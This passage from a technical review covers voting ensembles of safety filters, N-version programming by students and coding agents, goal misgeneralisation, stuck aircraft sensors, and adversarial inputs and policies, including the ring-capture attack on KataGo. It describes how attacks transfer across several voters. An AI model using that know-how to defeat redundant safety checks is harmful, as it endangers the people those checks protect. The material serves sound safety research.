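| One larger SABLAS filter with VC1 | 82.3% | 57.5% |

The ten DH filters caught 99.5% of unsafe actions but also rejected 81% of safe ones. If 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions were unsafe, this group would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 800 false alarms. The vote of all 30 filters would catch 8 and raise about 230. At ten decisions a second, the 30-filter vote would raise more than two false alarms every second, far too many for a system that brakes at each one.

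The DH results also show both halves of Condorcet's theorem. Voting made the group better at recognising unsafe actions, which a single DH filter usually judges correctly, and worse at recognising safe actions, which a single filter usually misjudges.

Five iDBF filters gained much less from voting than they would have if their errors had been independent. Five independent filters that each catch 71.1% of unsafe actions would catch about 85% by majority vote, but these five caught 73.1%. They used the same pretrained image network, which the team did not retrain, and they learned from the same scenes. The labels may also have caused shared errors. An action six frames before a collision is labelled safe, even though it may look almost identical to the unsafe action that follows, so all five filters could reasonably classify it as unsafe and be counted wrong.

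The 30-filter group gained more, partly because it was more diverse and partly because it was more cautious. A vote of the ten iDBF filters caught 69% of unsafe actions and allowed 84% of safe ones, and the ten SABLAS filters did about the same. Combining both groups with the ten DH filters raised the catch rate to 81% but reduced the share of safe actions allowed to 77%. DH filters reject most actions, safe or unsafe, and when all ten vote against an action, only 5 of the other 20 filters need to join them to block it. Including them therefore works much like lowering the number of votes needed for an alarm. The average of the two success rates still rose by two or three percentage points, so the extra diversity seems to have helped too.

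Tabbara and Sibai also tested whether one larger filter could perform as well as a group. Filters with eight to ten times as many weights as an ordinary member caught fewer unsafe actions, possibly because they fitted the limited training data too closely. Groups of five are therefore unlikely to have done better merely because they had more weights in total. The 30-filter group has more weights than any single filter tested, so its advantage is harder to interpret.

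Voting helped less in towns that were not used for training. In a separate test, the researchers trained filters on four simulated towns and tested them on three others. In the training towns, voting reduced classification errors by 10.7% relative to the average SABLAS filter and by 2.4% relative to the average iDBF filter. In the new towns, the reductions were 9.4% and 0.9%. The accidents followed similar patterns in all the towns, so this was a mild test of unfamiliar conditions.

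All these figures come from filters judging recorded scenes, not controlling a vehicle. A working filter must also replace a rejected action with a safe one. Computing exactly which acceptable action is closest, by majority vote, takes too long while driving, so Tabbara and Sibai suggest a shortcut that uses only the filters on the winning side of the vote.

### Handing control to one filter

Another option is to have the filters select which of them takes over. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tried this in a simulation where a car has to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. The basic controller drove forward without avoiding either vehicle. Five filters, trained identically except for their random seeds, each estimated how safe the next state would be and could also drive the car.

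Before the test, the researchers measured how much each filter tended to overestimate safety and subtracted a corresponding margin from its estimates. The basic controller stayed in charge as long as at least one filter still rated the next state as safe. When none did, the filter with the highest adjusted estimate took over.

In 50 trials, the car crashed or left the road 23 times with no filter and 4, 11, 1, 2 or 3 times with a single filter, depending on the seed. With the group, it failed twice if the choice of filter could change at every step, and three times if the chosen filter kept control until the danger had passed. The paper describes the group as matching its best member, but that member failed only once.

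Two failures in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so a difference of one failure means little. The gap between the group and the worst filter, 2 failures against 11, is much less likely to be chance. A developer who trained only one filter might have ended up with that one, so the group offers some protection against an unlucky seed. A group of only the first two filters failed six times, compared with four for the better of the two on its own.

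Under this rule, unlike majority voting, a single filter that wrongly rates a state as safe can stop the whole group from intervening. Subtracting a margin reduces the risk, and the filter that failed 11 times had the largest margin, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best filter. But each filter's margin is the same in every state, so it may be far too small for a filter that is badly wrong only in a rare state. The experiment did not include a majority vote of the five filters, so it cannot show which rule is safer.

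### How much testing is behind these results?

Results from one group of controllers are hard to generalise because controllers trained with different seeds can differ in safety. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, which did not test voting, measured how often controllers with different seeds had a catastrophe in simulated driving. On the hardest level, with ten seeds for each of two training methods, the standard deviation between seeds was 12.2 percentage points for one method and 8.9 for the other. Each controller drove only 50 episodes, but chance variation over 50 episodes produces a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so the controllers themselves differed in safety. The overtaking study trained only one set of five controllers, so a different set could have given a different result. Hans and Udluft trained a new group for each of 50 data sets, which makes their comparison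 much stronger evidence.

Researchers have tested voting on some problems closer to practical use. Teitgen, Monsuez and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Collision Avoidance to Enhance Decision-Making Reliability*, proposed two voting systems for unmanned boats, whose controllers can perform much worse when something disturbs the model, its training data or its surroundings. They report that both systems made obstacle-avoidance decisions more robust. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines three different image networks and examines the possible consequences of their recognition errors on the road. This is more useful than just counting errors, because some misread signs are much more dangerous than others, but the networks recognise signs without choosing the vehicle's actions.

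The main experiments differ both in what they measured and in how fairly they compared the costs.

| Study | What it measured | Resources compared with a single controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hans and Udluft | Whether the pole stays up | Same data, but a separate training run for every voter |
| *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* | Average reward | Same experience, but about 3.5 days of computing per Atari run instead of 2 |
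| Saphal and colleagues | Average reward | One training run for the whole group |
| Pochelu and colleagues | Total reward and its spread | Same number of training runs |
| Song and colleagues | Average reward | Same trained agents, but all of them must run during play |
| Tabbara and Sibai | Unsafe and safe actions classified correctly | Up to 30 small filters, against one with eight to ten times the weights of a member |
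| Tabbara and colleagues | Crashes and road departures | Five training runs instead of one |

Running the finished group can take less time or computation than the number of voters suggests. In tests by Pochelu and colleagues, going from one network to eight only doubled the time needed to choose an action. Tabbara and Sibai reduced computation by running two filters first and the full group of 30 only when those two disagreed. Two filters of similar ability disagreed in 22% of cases, and this method caught 76% of unsafe actions, compared with 81% when the full group was always used.

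Only three of the studies in the table counted failures directly. The other studies that trained controllers with rewards measured the reward instead, even when the task involved danger. In the motor simulator used by Pochelu and colleagues, for example, exceeding a safety limit ends the episode with the lowest possible reward, so a higher total reward could mean fewer violations or just better control between violations.

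None of the studies came close to measuring the failure rates that safety engineers require. The longest failure-free record comes from the mixed pole-balancing groups, which combined ten networks of each design and were trained on 100 recordings. Hans and Udluft ran each of the 50 groups 100 times, for a total of about 417 simulated hours, and the pole never fell. This gives 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about one fall in 140 hours, and that limit is far above the one-in-a-billion target for civil aircraft.

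## Why do separately built systems fail on the same inputs?

Ordinary programs are much easier to check for shared failures than trained controllers, because a computer can run them on a million inputs and compare every answer with a known correct one. Researchers did this with programs written by students in the 1980s and by AI systems in 2026. Both times, the separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting still removed most of the failures, but some of the reasons it worked do not apply to controllers.

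### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write the same program, which had to decide whether a missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. The program received up to 100 points from a simulated radar and checked which of 15 geometric conditions they met, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results to make the decision.

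Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a version in Pascal, under instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. The experimenters then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs, including intermediate results, was wrong. The experimenters estimated that a real system might take about 20 years to encounter a million such unusual radar events.

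Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly more than the other 26 combined.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs would fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails at rate pᵢ, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

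P₀ = Π (1 − pᵢ)  and  P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

so two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The experiment produced 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations.

More than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these, exactly three on 343, and between four and eight on the remaining 361. For some pairs of programs, the failures overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Californian programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

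### The mistakes behind the joint failures

The experimenters found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Many of the others were slips that any programmer makes. For instance, one program used the wrong index to look up a coordinate and failed 1,297 times as a result.

The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them give different answers in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

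Knight and Leveson attributed these two mistakes to a poor understanding of geometry and of numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Even the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures because some inputs are hard to handle in several parts of the solution.

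Bishop describes another cause, called error masking. Suppose a vehicle should brake if there is a pedestrian, a red light or a stopped car ahead. In nine out of ten scenes with a pedestrian, one of the other reasons to brake is also present, so missing the pedestrian does no harm. If two programs each independently miss 10% of pedestrians, each fails to brake in 1% of these scenes. From those rates, a tester would expect both to fail in 0.01% of the scenes. Both fail in 0.1%, ten times as often, because missing a pedestrian affects both programs' braking in the same scenes, those with no other reason to brake. In general the factor is 1/P, where P is the share of scenes in which nothing else hides the error.

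The launch specification contains many of these either-or conditions, and Bishop considers it something of a worst case for error masking. A later NASA experiment used a navigation problem with little scope for masking, but its programs still failed on the same inputs, largely because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

### Would better programmers have avoided this?

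The result was controversial because N-version programming relies on separate teams making different mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered objections from Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed the method, and three of his former students.

Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in those of Avizienis's experiments that reported failure rates. Another critic said 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. But the students had already tested their own programs, and a separate study with eight programs found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated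 failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also pointed to a later experiment at Avizienis's university, in which six teams wrote flight-control software from a 64-page specification, compared with six pages for the launch specification. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that a voter compares outputs rather than faults, and that the published papers gave no failure rates for these programs. They also argued that the specification was long because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

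A more relevant objection for safety systems is that Knight and Leveson counted a group as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. With a fallback available, two different wrong answers are much less dangerous than two identical ones, because the voter can detect that there is no majority. But when the researchers recounted the launch programs' votes separately for each output, the results were identical. Each output is either true or false, so two wrong answers for the same output always match.

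The strongest reply came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that versions did not fail independently on the one problem they tested. They wrote that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions.

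### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Coding agents, language models that write, run and correct code on their own, have made it much cheaper to write 27 versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the resulting 69 configurations, 12 produced no program, five produced one that crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the other 48 on a million random inputs.

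The agents' programs failed on an average of 387 inputs each, compared with about 700 for the students' programs in 1986, and 27 of the agents' 48 programs never failed. But on 429 inputs, two or more of the agents' programs failed, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. If the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, while the circle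 through all three has a radius of 4.25. With a limit of 3, a program that makes this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

This mistake rarely affects the output, so testing can easily miss it. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs, as many of these programs did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Changing the programming language did not reduce shared failures. In each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs, while only 24 such inputs for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal would be expected if failures were independent. A language affects how a program expresses a calculation, but here the programs calculated the wrong circle, an error that can be made in any of the three languages.

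Using different agents reduced identical failures only slightly. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Ron and colleagues note that the models may have learned from much of the same text and that some are closely related. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. A developer who had used only Codex would have avoided the mistake without voting, but could not have known this in advance.

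Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller problem they found, where the specification didn't say which of two angles to compare and rounding made the choice matter. It fits the circle mistake less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle is an unambiguous question.

### How much voting helped in the two experiments

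Ron and colleagues then tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The table compares their results with those from 1986. The 1986 voting figures come from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000).

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
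| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |

Voting cut the average number of failures 19-fold in 1986 but only threefold in 2026, even though the agents' programs had fewer joint failures. The benefit of voting depends on how many programs fail on each input. In 1986, most joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, so a random group of three seldom contained two that failed on the same input. The 2026 figures match a case in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of all groups of three would then contain at least two of those 18, and the vote in those groups would fail on all 419 inputs.

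Voting did not remove that cluster of failures. The worst group of three programs still failed on 419 inputs, though this was far fewer than the 10,469 on which the worst single program failed. A large part of the average gain came from outvoting that one program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs failed on an average of 173 inputs each, not much more than the average of 131 for a vote of three.

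In both experiments, a majority vote among all the programs would have been right on every input. No more than eight of the 27 student programs ever failed at once, and 27 of the 48 agent programs never failed. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, adding versions improves the vote in such cases, but the improvement can still be slow. Going from three agent programs to five only reduces the chance of failing on the 419 inputs from 31% to 27%.

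### Do other programming problems give the same result?

Both experiments used the same problem, which may be unusual. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 problems from programming contests in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three kinds of prompt, and the researchers discarded any solution that failed three basic tests.

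They then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that gain and votes among five achieved 44%, so the two extra programs hardly helped. Average reliability, which counts a group as correct only if it passes every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

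Three programs from different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 27% for three from the same model. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, while mixing prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%, although one of the prompts explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three programs and 69% with five, so it helps to choose models whose failures overlap little.

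The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary inputs. This is a bad sign for safety, because dangerous situations are often unusual too.

Counting how often programs fail the same tests can also underestimate how much their flaws have in common. In one problem, programs had to determine whether equal values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. These programs could fail together on a new set of test inputs.

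Stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available. But programs from the same strong model still failed together, and no combination of models did better than the best single model. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

### What trained controllers have in common

A controller's specification is everything that stays the same when the developer changes the seed. This usually includes the reward, the simulator, the training data and the design of the network. Mistakes in it are harder to notice than mistakes in a written specification, because a training algorithm can't detect that the reward differs from what the developer intended. When one of Knight and Leveson's students found a general flaw in their written specification, the experimenters sent a correction to everybody.

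Testing removes individual mistakes more effectively than shared ones. Bishop describes an experiment in which three teams wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the shared specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing can have the same effect on controllers. A developer who tests them in the training simulator will discard the runs that went badly by chance, but will keep every controller that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator, because those controllers score well.

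A shared mistake can also come from an ambiguity in the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

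Collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training, so the agents could not learn from it which one was the goal. Training more agents from new seeds does not add that information. A vote would help only if most of them happened to learn to seek the coin. Putting the coin in random places in some training levels did make the failure less common, because it gave the agents evidence about the goal.

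When two rules fit the training data equally well, neural networks often learn the simpler one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The networks learned to use the digit, which is easier to recognise, and ignored the photograph. When the researchers replaced the digits with random ones, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Ensembles can fail to correct this bias because members trained from different seeds tend to rely on the same simple feature.

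The five driving programs could have the same problem. Suppose every pedestrian in their training data uses a marked crossing. Braking for the stripes on the road then works as well in training as braking for people, and stripes are easier to detect. All five programs may learn to brake for the stripes, and so continue towards a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. A sixth program trained on the same data would probably do so too.

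Voting may therefore help controllers less than it would have helped the launch programs. In both launch experiments, most programs were right on every input, so a large enough vote would have corrected every failure. When controllers share a flaw, the majority can be wrong, as it would have been among Cowling's ten Diffusion Policy controllers that hardly ever moved the arm.

### Making the controllers differ on purpose

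Developers can deliberately build the voters in different ways, which Littlewood and colleagues call forced diversity. It helps most when it changes which situations are difficult. In the 2026 experiments, changing the model did this more often than changing the programming language, which seldom did. For controllers, changing the seed is probably the least effective option, and using different data, rewards, simulators or methods is more likely to change what a controller gets wrong.

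Deliberately training the programs differently is most useful against mistakes that nobody has found yet. For example, if three of the five driving programs learn from a second city, where pedestrians cross anywhere, they can outvote the two that brake only for crosswalk stripes. But if the developer already knows that such pedestrians are missing from the data, it is better to add them to the training of all five. Similarly, if the developer knows that the reward leaves out cyclists, it is better to correct the reward for all five.

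Separate teams could also write separate rewards, so that an omission by one team affects only its own controllers. However, drawing on experiments with software, Bishop notes that different specifications may not be equivalent, and thinks developers would in practice use one good specification unless they could prove that the alternatives matched. Two rewards that weight speed and comfort differently would lead controllers to disagree about many harmless decisions, which could split the votes for a safe action.

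Training controllers in two simulators can expose habits that depend on one simulator's errors, such as dropping a peg and grasping it again. Controllers trained in a simulator that models contact differently would be less likely to learn that habit. If both simulators omit the same thing, such as fog, the controllers will still share the resulting weakness.

Systems differ more when they do the task in different ways, which engineers call functional diversity. A nuclear plant can stop its reaction with shutdown rods or with water containing boron. A vehicle could combine a controller that learned from camera images with a simple radar system that brakes for anything close ahead. Bishop recommends functional diversity where possible, because programs written to the same specification are all wrong if the specification is wrong. Using different sensors also removes the shared input, which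 can otherwise cause every voter to fail. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that functional diversity does not guarantee independent failures, because two development teams may still find the same situations difficult.

Giving copies of one program slightly different inputs takes less work. Littlewood and colleagues describe how Ammann and Knight tried this with the launch programs from 1986. When a program failed, they ran it again on a slightly altered input. Depending on the fault, it failed again from 0% to 99% of the time. Slightly shifted camera images might correct a controller that fails only at one exact angle. They would do little for one that has learned to brake for stripes, because a small shift doesn't add stripes to the road.

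Forced diversity can also make a group less safe if the alternative method is much less reliable. Even if the second method fails mostly in different situations, it may still fail so often in situations that are difficult for the first that two controllers of the first kind would be safer. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) found in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* that existing knowledge did not support strong general recommendations about how to create diversity.

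### Several ordinary versions or one good one?

Every extra version costs money that could be spent on improving a single one. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several versions are more reliable than one good one and are cost-effective in the long run, especially when failures are expensive. His argument does not require the versions to fail independently. With the 1986 programs, a vote of three cut failures 19-fold on average, so a developer with enough money for three programs would have to make a single program 19 times as reliable to match that.

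Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini tested this by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. Removing only the worst program halved the average failure rate of a single program but barely changed that of a vote, so the advantage fell from 19-fold to 11-fold. Removing more programs eventually increased the advantage, as Hatton predicted, and it was 92-fold with the 15 worst gone.

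The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite pattern. The researchers tested them under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. A vote of three only halved failures where a single program failed on 38 inputs in a million, but cut them 64-fold where a single program failed on 6,387 in a million. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it does show that a developer cannot assume the advantage measured on mediocre programs will also apply to good ones.

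The gain for a particular group can also differ greatly from the average. Some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, 60% to 80% of groups of three corrected every failure, depending on the conditions, but some of the others hardly improved on a single program.

Airbus uses different flight control programs within each A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers. That communication helps them find mistakes in the requirements, and such mistakes would affect every version of the program.

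Whether it is better to train more controllers or collect more data depends on where the mistakes come from. Training four more copies protects well against one unlucky training run, like the single program that caused about half of the failures in each of the launch experiments. If all five controllers brake for crosswalk stripes, the money would be better spent on recording pedestrians who cross where there are no stripes.

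## Can one faulty input or one attack defeat every voter?

Controllers with different training data, rewards and designs can still fail together if they all read the same input. If mud covers a vehicle's only camera, none of its five driving programs can brake for a pedestrian who doesn't appear in the image. Failures of a shared sensor therefore set a minimum error rate that adding controllers cannot reduce. Suppose five controllers each err independently in 1% of scenes, so that their majority errs about once in 100,000 scenes. If the camera fails in one scene in 10,000, and every controller then makes the wrong choice, camera failures cause about ten times as many wrong majority decisions as the controllers' independent errors.

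A developer can train the programs to stop when the image goes black. A sensor stuck at a plausible value is harder to notice, and using three sensors instead of one does not always help.

### Two stuck sensors and a working one

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit. According to the interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), sensor 1 stayed at 4.2° and sensor 2 at 4.6° from eight or nine minutes after take-off.

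The flight computers used the third sensor only as a check on the others. They compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers calculated the angle of attack from those two alone.

The protection acts at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the limit had fallen to 4.2° and the computers were calculating an angle of 4.5°, so they lowered the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The captain, who had taken over by then, stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back. The aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet.

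When two sensors stick at similar values, the correct reading is the one farthest from the average. If the third sensor had read 1° while the other two were stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°, the average would have been 3.3°. The stuck readings would have been 0.9° and 1.3° away from it, and the correct one 2.3° away. Using the middle reading would not have solved the problem either, since 4.2° is also a stuck value.

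The technicians on the ground were misled at first too, because the aircraft's fault display showed a failure message for sensor 3. They suggested switching off the unit that processed its data if necessary. The crew tried this, but nothing changed. After looking at the readings, the technicians suspected that sensors 1 and 2 were stuck, and the crew switched off unit 2. With only one accepted unit left, the computers changed to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft handled normally again. The crew, who had been holding the stick back for almost an hour, landed safely.

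Airbus responded within about five weeks by telling crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened, and the European regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory. A 2016 US Department of Transportation rule then required software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. A 2017 rule from the same department required airlines to replace certain sensors. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required another software upgrade with improved monitoring. A monitor can catch such a fault without a vote, for instance by checking for a reading that stays constant while the aircraft's speed and pitch change.

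The same kind of fault had already contributed to a fatal accident in 2008, when an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigators, BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight. The crew later lost control while testing the protection against stalling. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice had blocked the sensors without the crew knowing, and the aircraft stalled. On the Lufthansa flight, stuck sensors instead triggered the protection when there was no danger of a stall.

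Three matching sensors can fail together. EASA (2012) describes an Airbus A330 on which every angle-of-attack sensor stuck during a climb. Investigators suspected the cause was a type of plate fitted to all of them.

### A different sensor for each controller

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to share a fault. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, tried this on a one-fifth-scale vehicle driving around an oval track. They trained three networks to imitate the same expert, a control program that drove 100 laps. One network read the vehicle's position and motion from GPS, another read the left camera, and the third read the right camera.

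Each network proposed a steering command with an uncertainty estimate, and the vehicle followed the command with the lowest estimated uncertainty instead of taking a vote. To estimate uncertainty, the team ran each network ten times on the same input with random connections switched off, then added the variance of the ten proposals to the average error variance that the network predicted. An unfamiliar input should make the ten proposals differ more.

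Each network could drive the vehicle alone until the batteries ran out. The researchers then disturbed each network's sensor, either by making the GPS position jump off the track or by adding grey bars to the camera image. Each network crashed promptly in all ten of its tests. The group of three completed 51 laps without a crash, including 18 with disturbances. The table shows how often each network was in control.

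| Sensor disturbed | GPS network | Left-camera network | Right-camera network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The disturbances were intermittent, so a network could still be useful between them. When both cameras were disturbed, two of the three proposals could be wrong at once, and a majority vote might have failed. But the vehicle mostly followed the GPS network and stayed on the track.

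This method works only if a faulty sensor makes its network less certain. The GPS jumps raised the GPS network's uncertainty by orders of magnitude, but the bars on the left camera's image only doubled the uncertainty of that camera's network. A sensor stuck at a plausible value, like those on the Lufthansa flight, might not raise its network's uncertainty at all, and that network could then keep control. A majority vote would handle that case better if the other two sensors worked. The two cameras also share some causes of failure, such as darkness, so the vehicle had fewer than three fully separate sources of information.

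### Inputs designed to mislead

Sensor faults happen by accident, but an attacker can search for inputs that controllers handle badly. An adversarial input is one chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. An input made to mislead one model transfers if it also misleads another. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead several voters without studying each one.

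Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, measured how well attacks transfer between controllers trained to play four Atari games. For each game and each of three training methods, they trained five controllers from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then altered the images the controllers received during play and recorded the scores.

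Alterations that changed each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range often cut the score by half or more when they were designed for the controller under attack. Alterations designed for a controller with different starting weights did less damage, and those designed for a controller trained by a different method did less still. In most games, however, even these could reduce the score significantly, especially when larger. For most combinations of game and training method, alterations concentrated on a few pixels were almost as effective against controllers trained by a different method as direct attacks were.

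Transfer doesn't seem to require shared training data, since each of these controllers gathered its own experience. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) tested two networks of similar design that learned from the same recorded games but ended with different weights. Inputs made to mislead one also affected the other. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described transfer between controllers for the same task as strong, even between different kinds of network, but left a test of its own attack to future work.

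None of these experiments included a vote. A lower score shows that an alteration harmed a controller, but it does not show that several controllers chose the same wrong action at the same moment. The results do show that a developer cannot rely on different starting weights to stop an attack on one controller from also working on others.

### One strategy against several Go programs

An attacker can also mislead a controller without altering its input, by acting in ways that lead it into situations it handles badly. The best-studied example is in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker made only legal moves and lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games with KataGo set to play well above the level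 of the best humans.

The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The 97.3% figure is for a search of about 4,000 positions per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home computers. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A rule like the model vehicle's, which hands control to the most confident program, could therefore have chosen KataGo just when it was about to lose.

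The researchers then tested the same attacker, without further training, against two Go programs that other groups had trained separately. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so the attack did transfer, but it was far less reliable than against KataGo.

The strategy transferred much better when a person used it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against a customised version of KataGo run by somebody else. The same player also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The unadapted attacker's low win rates therefore understated how much the programs' weaknesses had in common. The attacker had learned to predict KataGo's moves, so different moves from other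 programs disrupted its plan. A person could adjust to those moves and still exploit the same misjudgement of ring-shaped groups.

KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack in December 2022. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions, which searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when that version searched about 4,000 positions per move.

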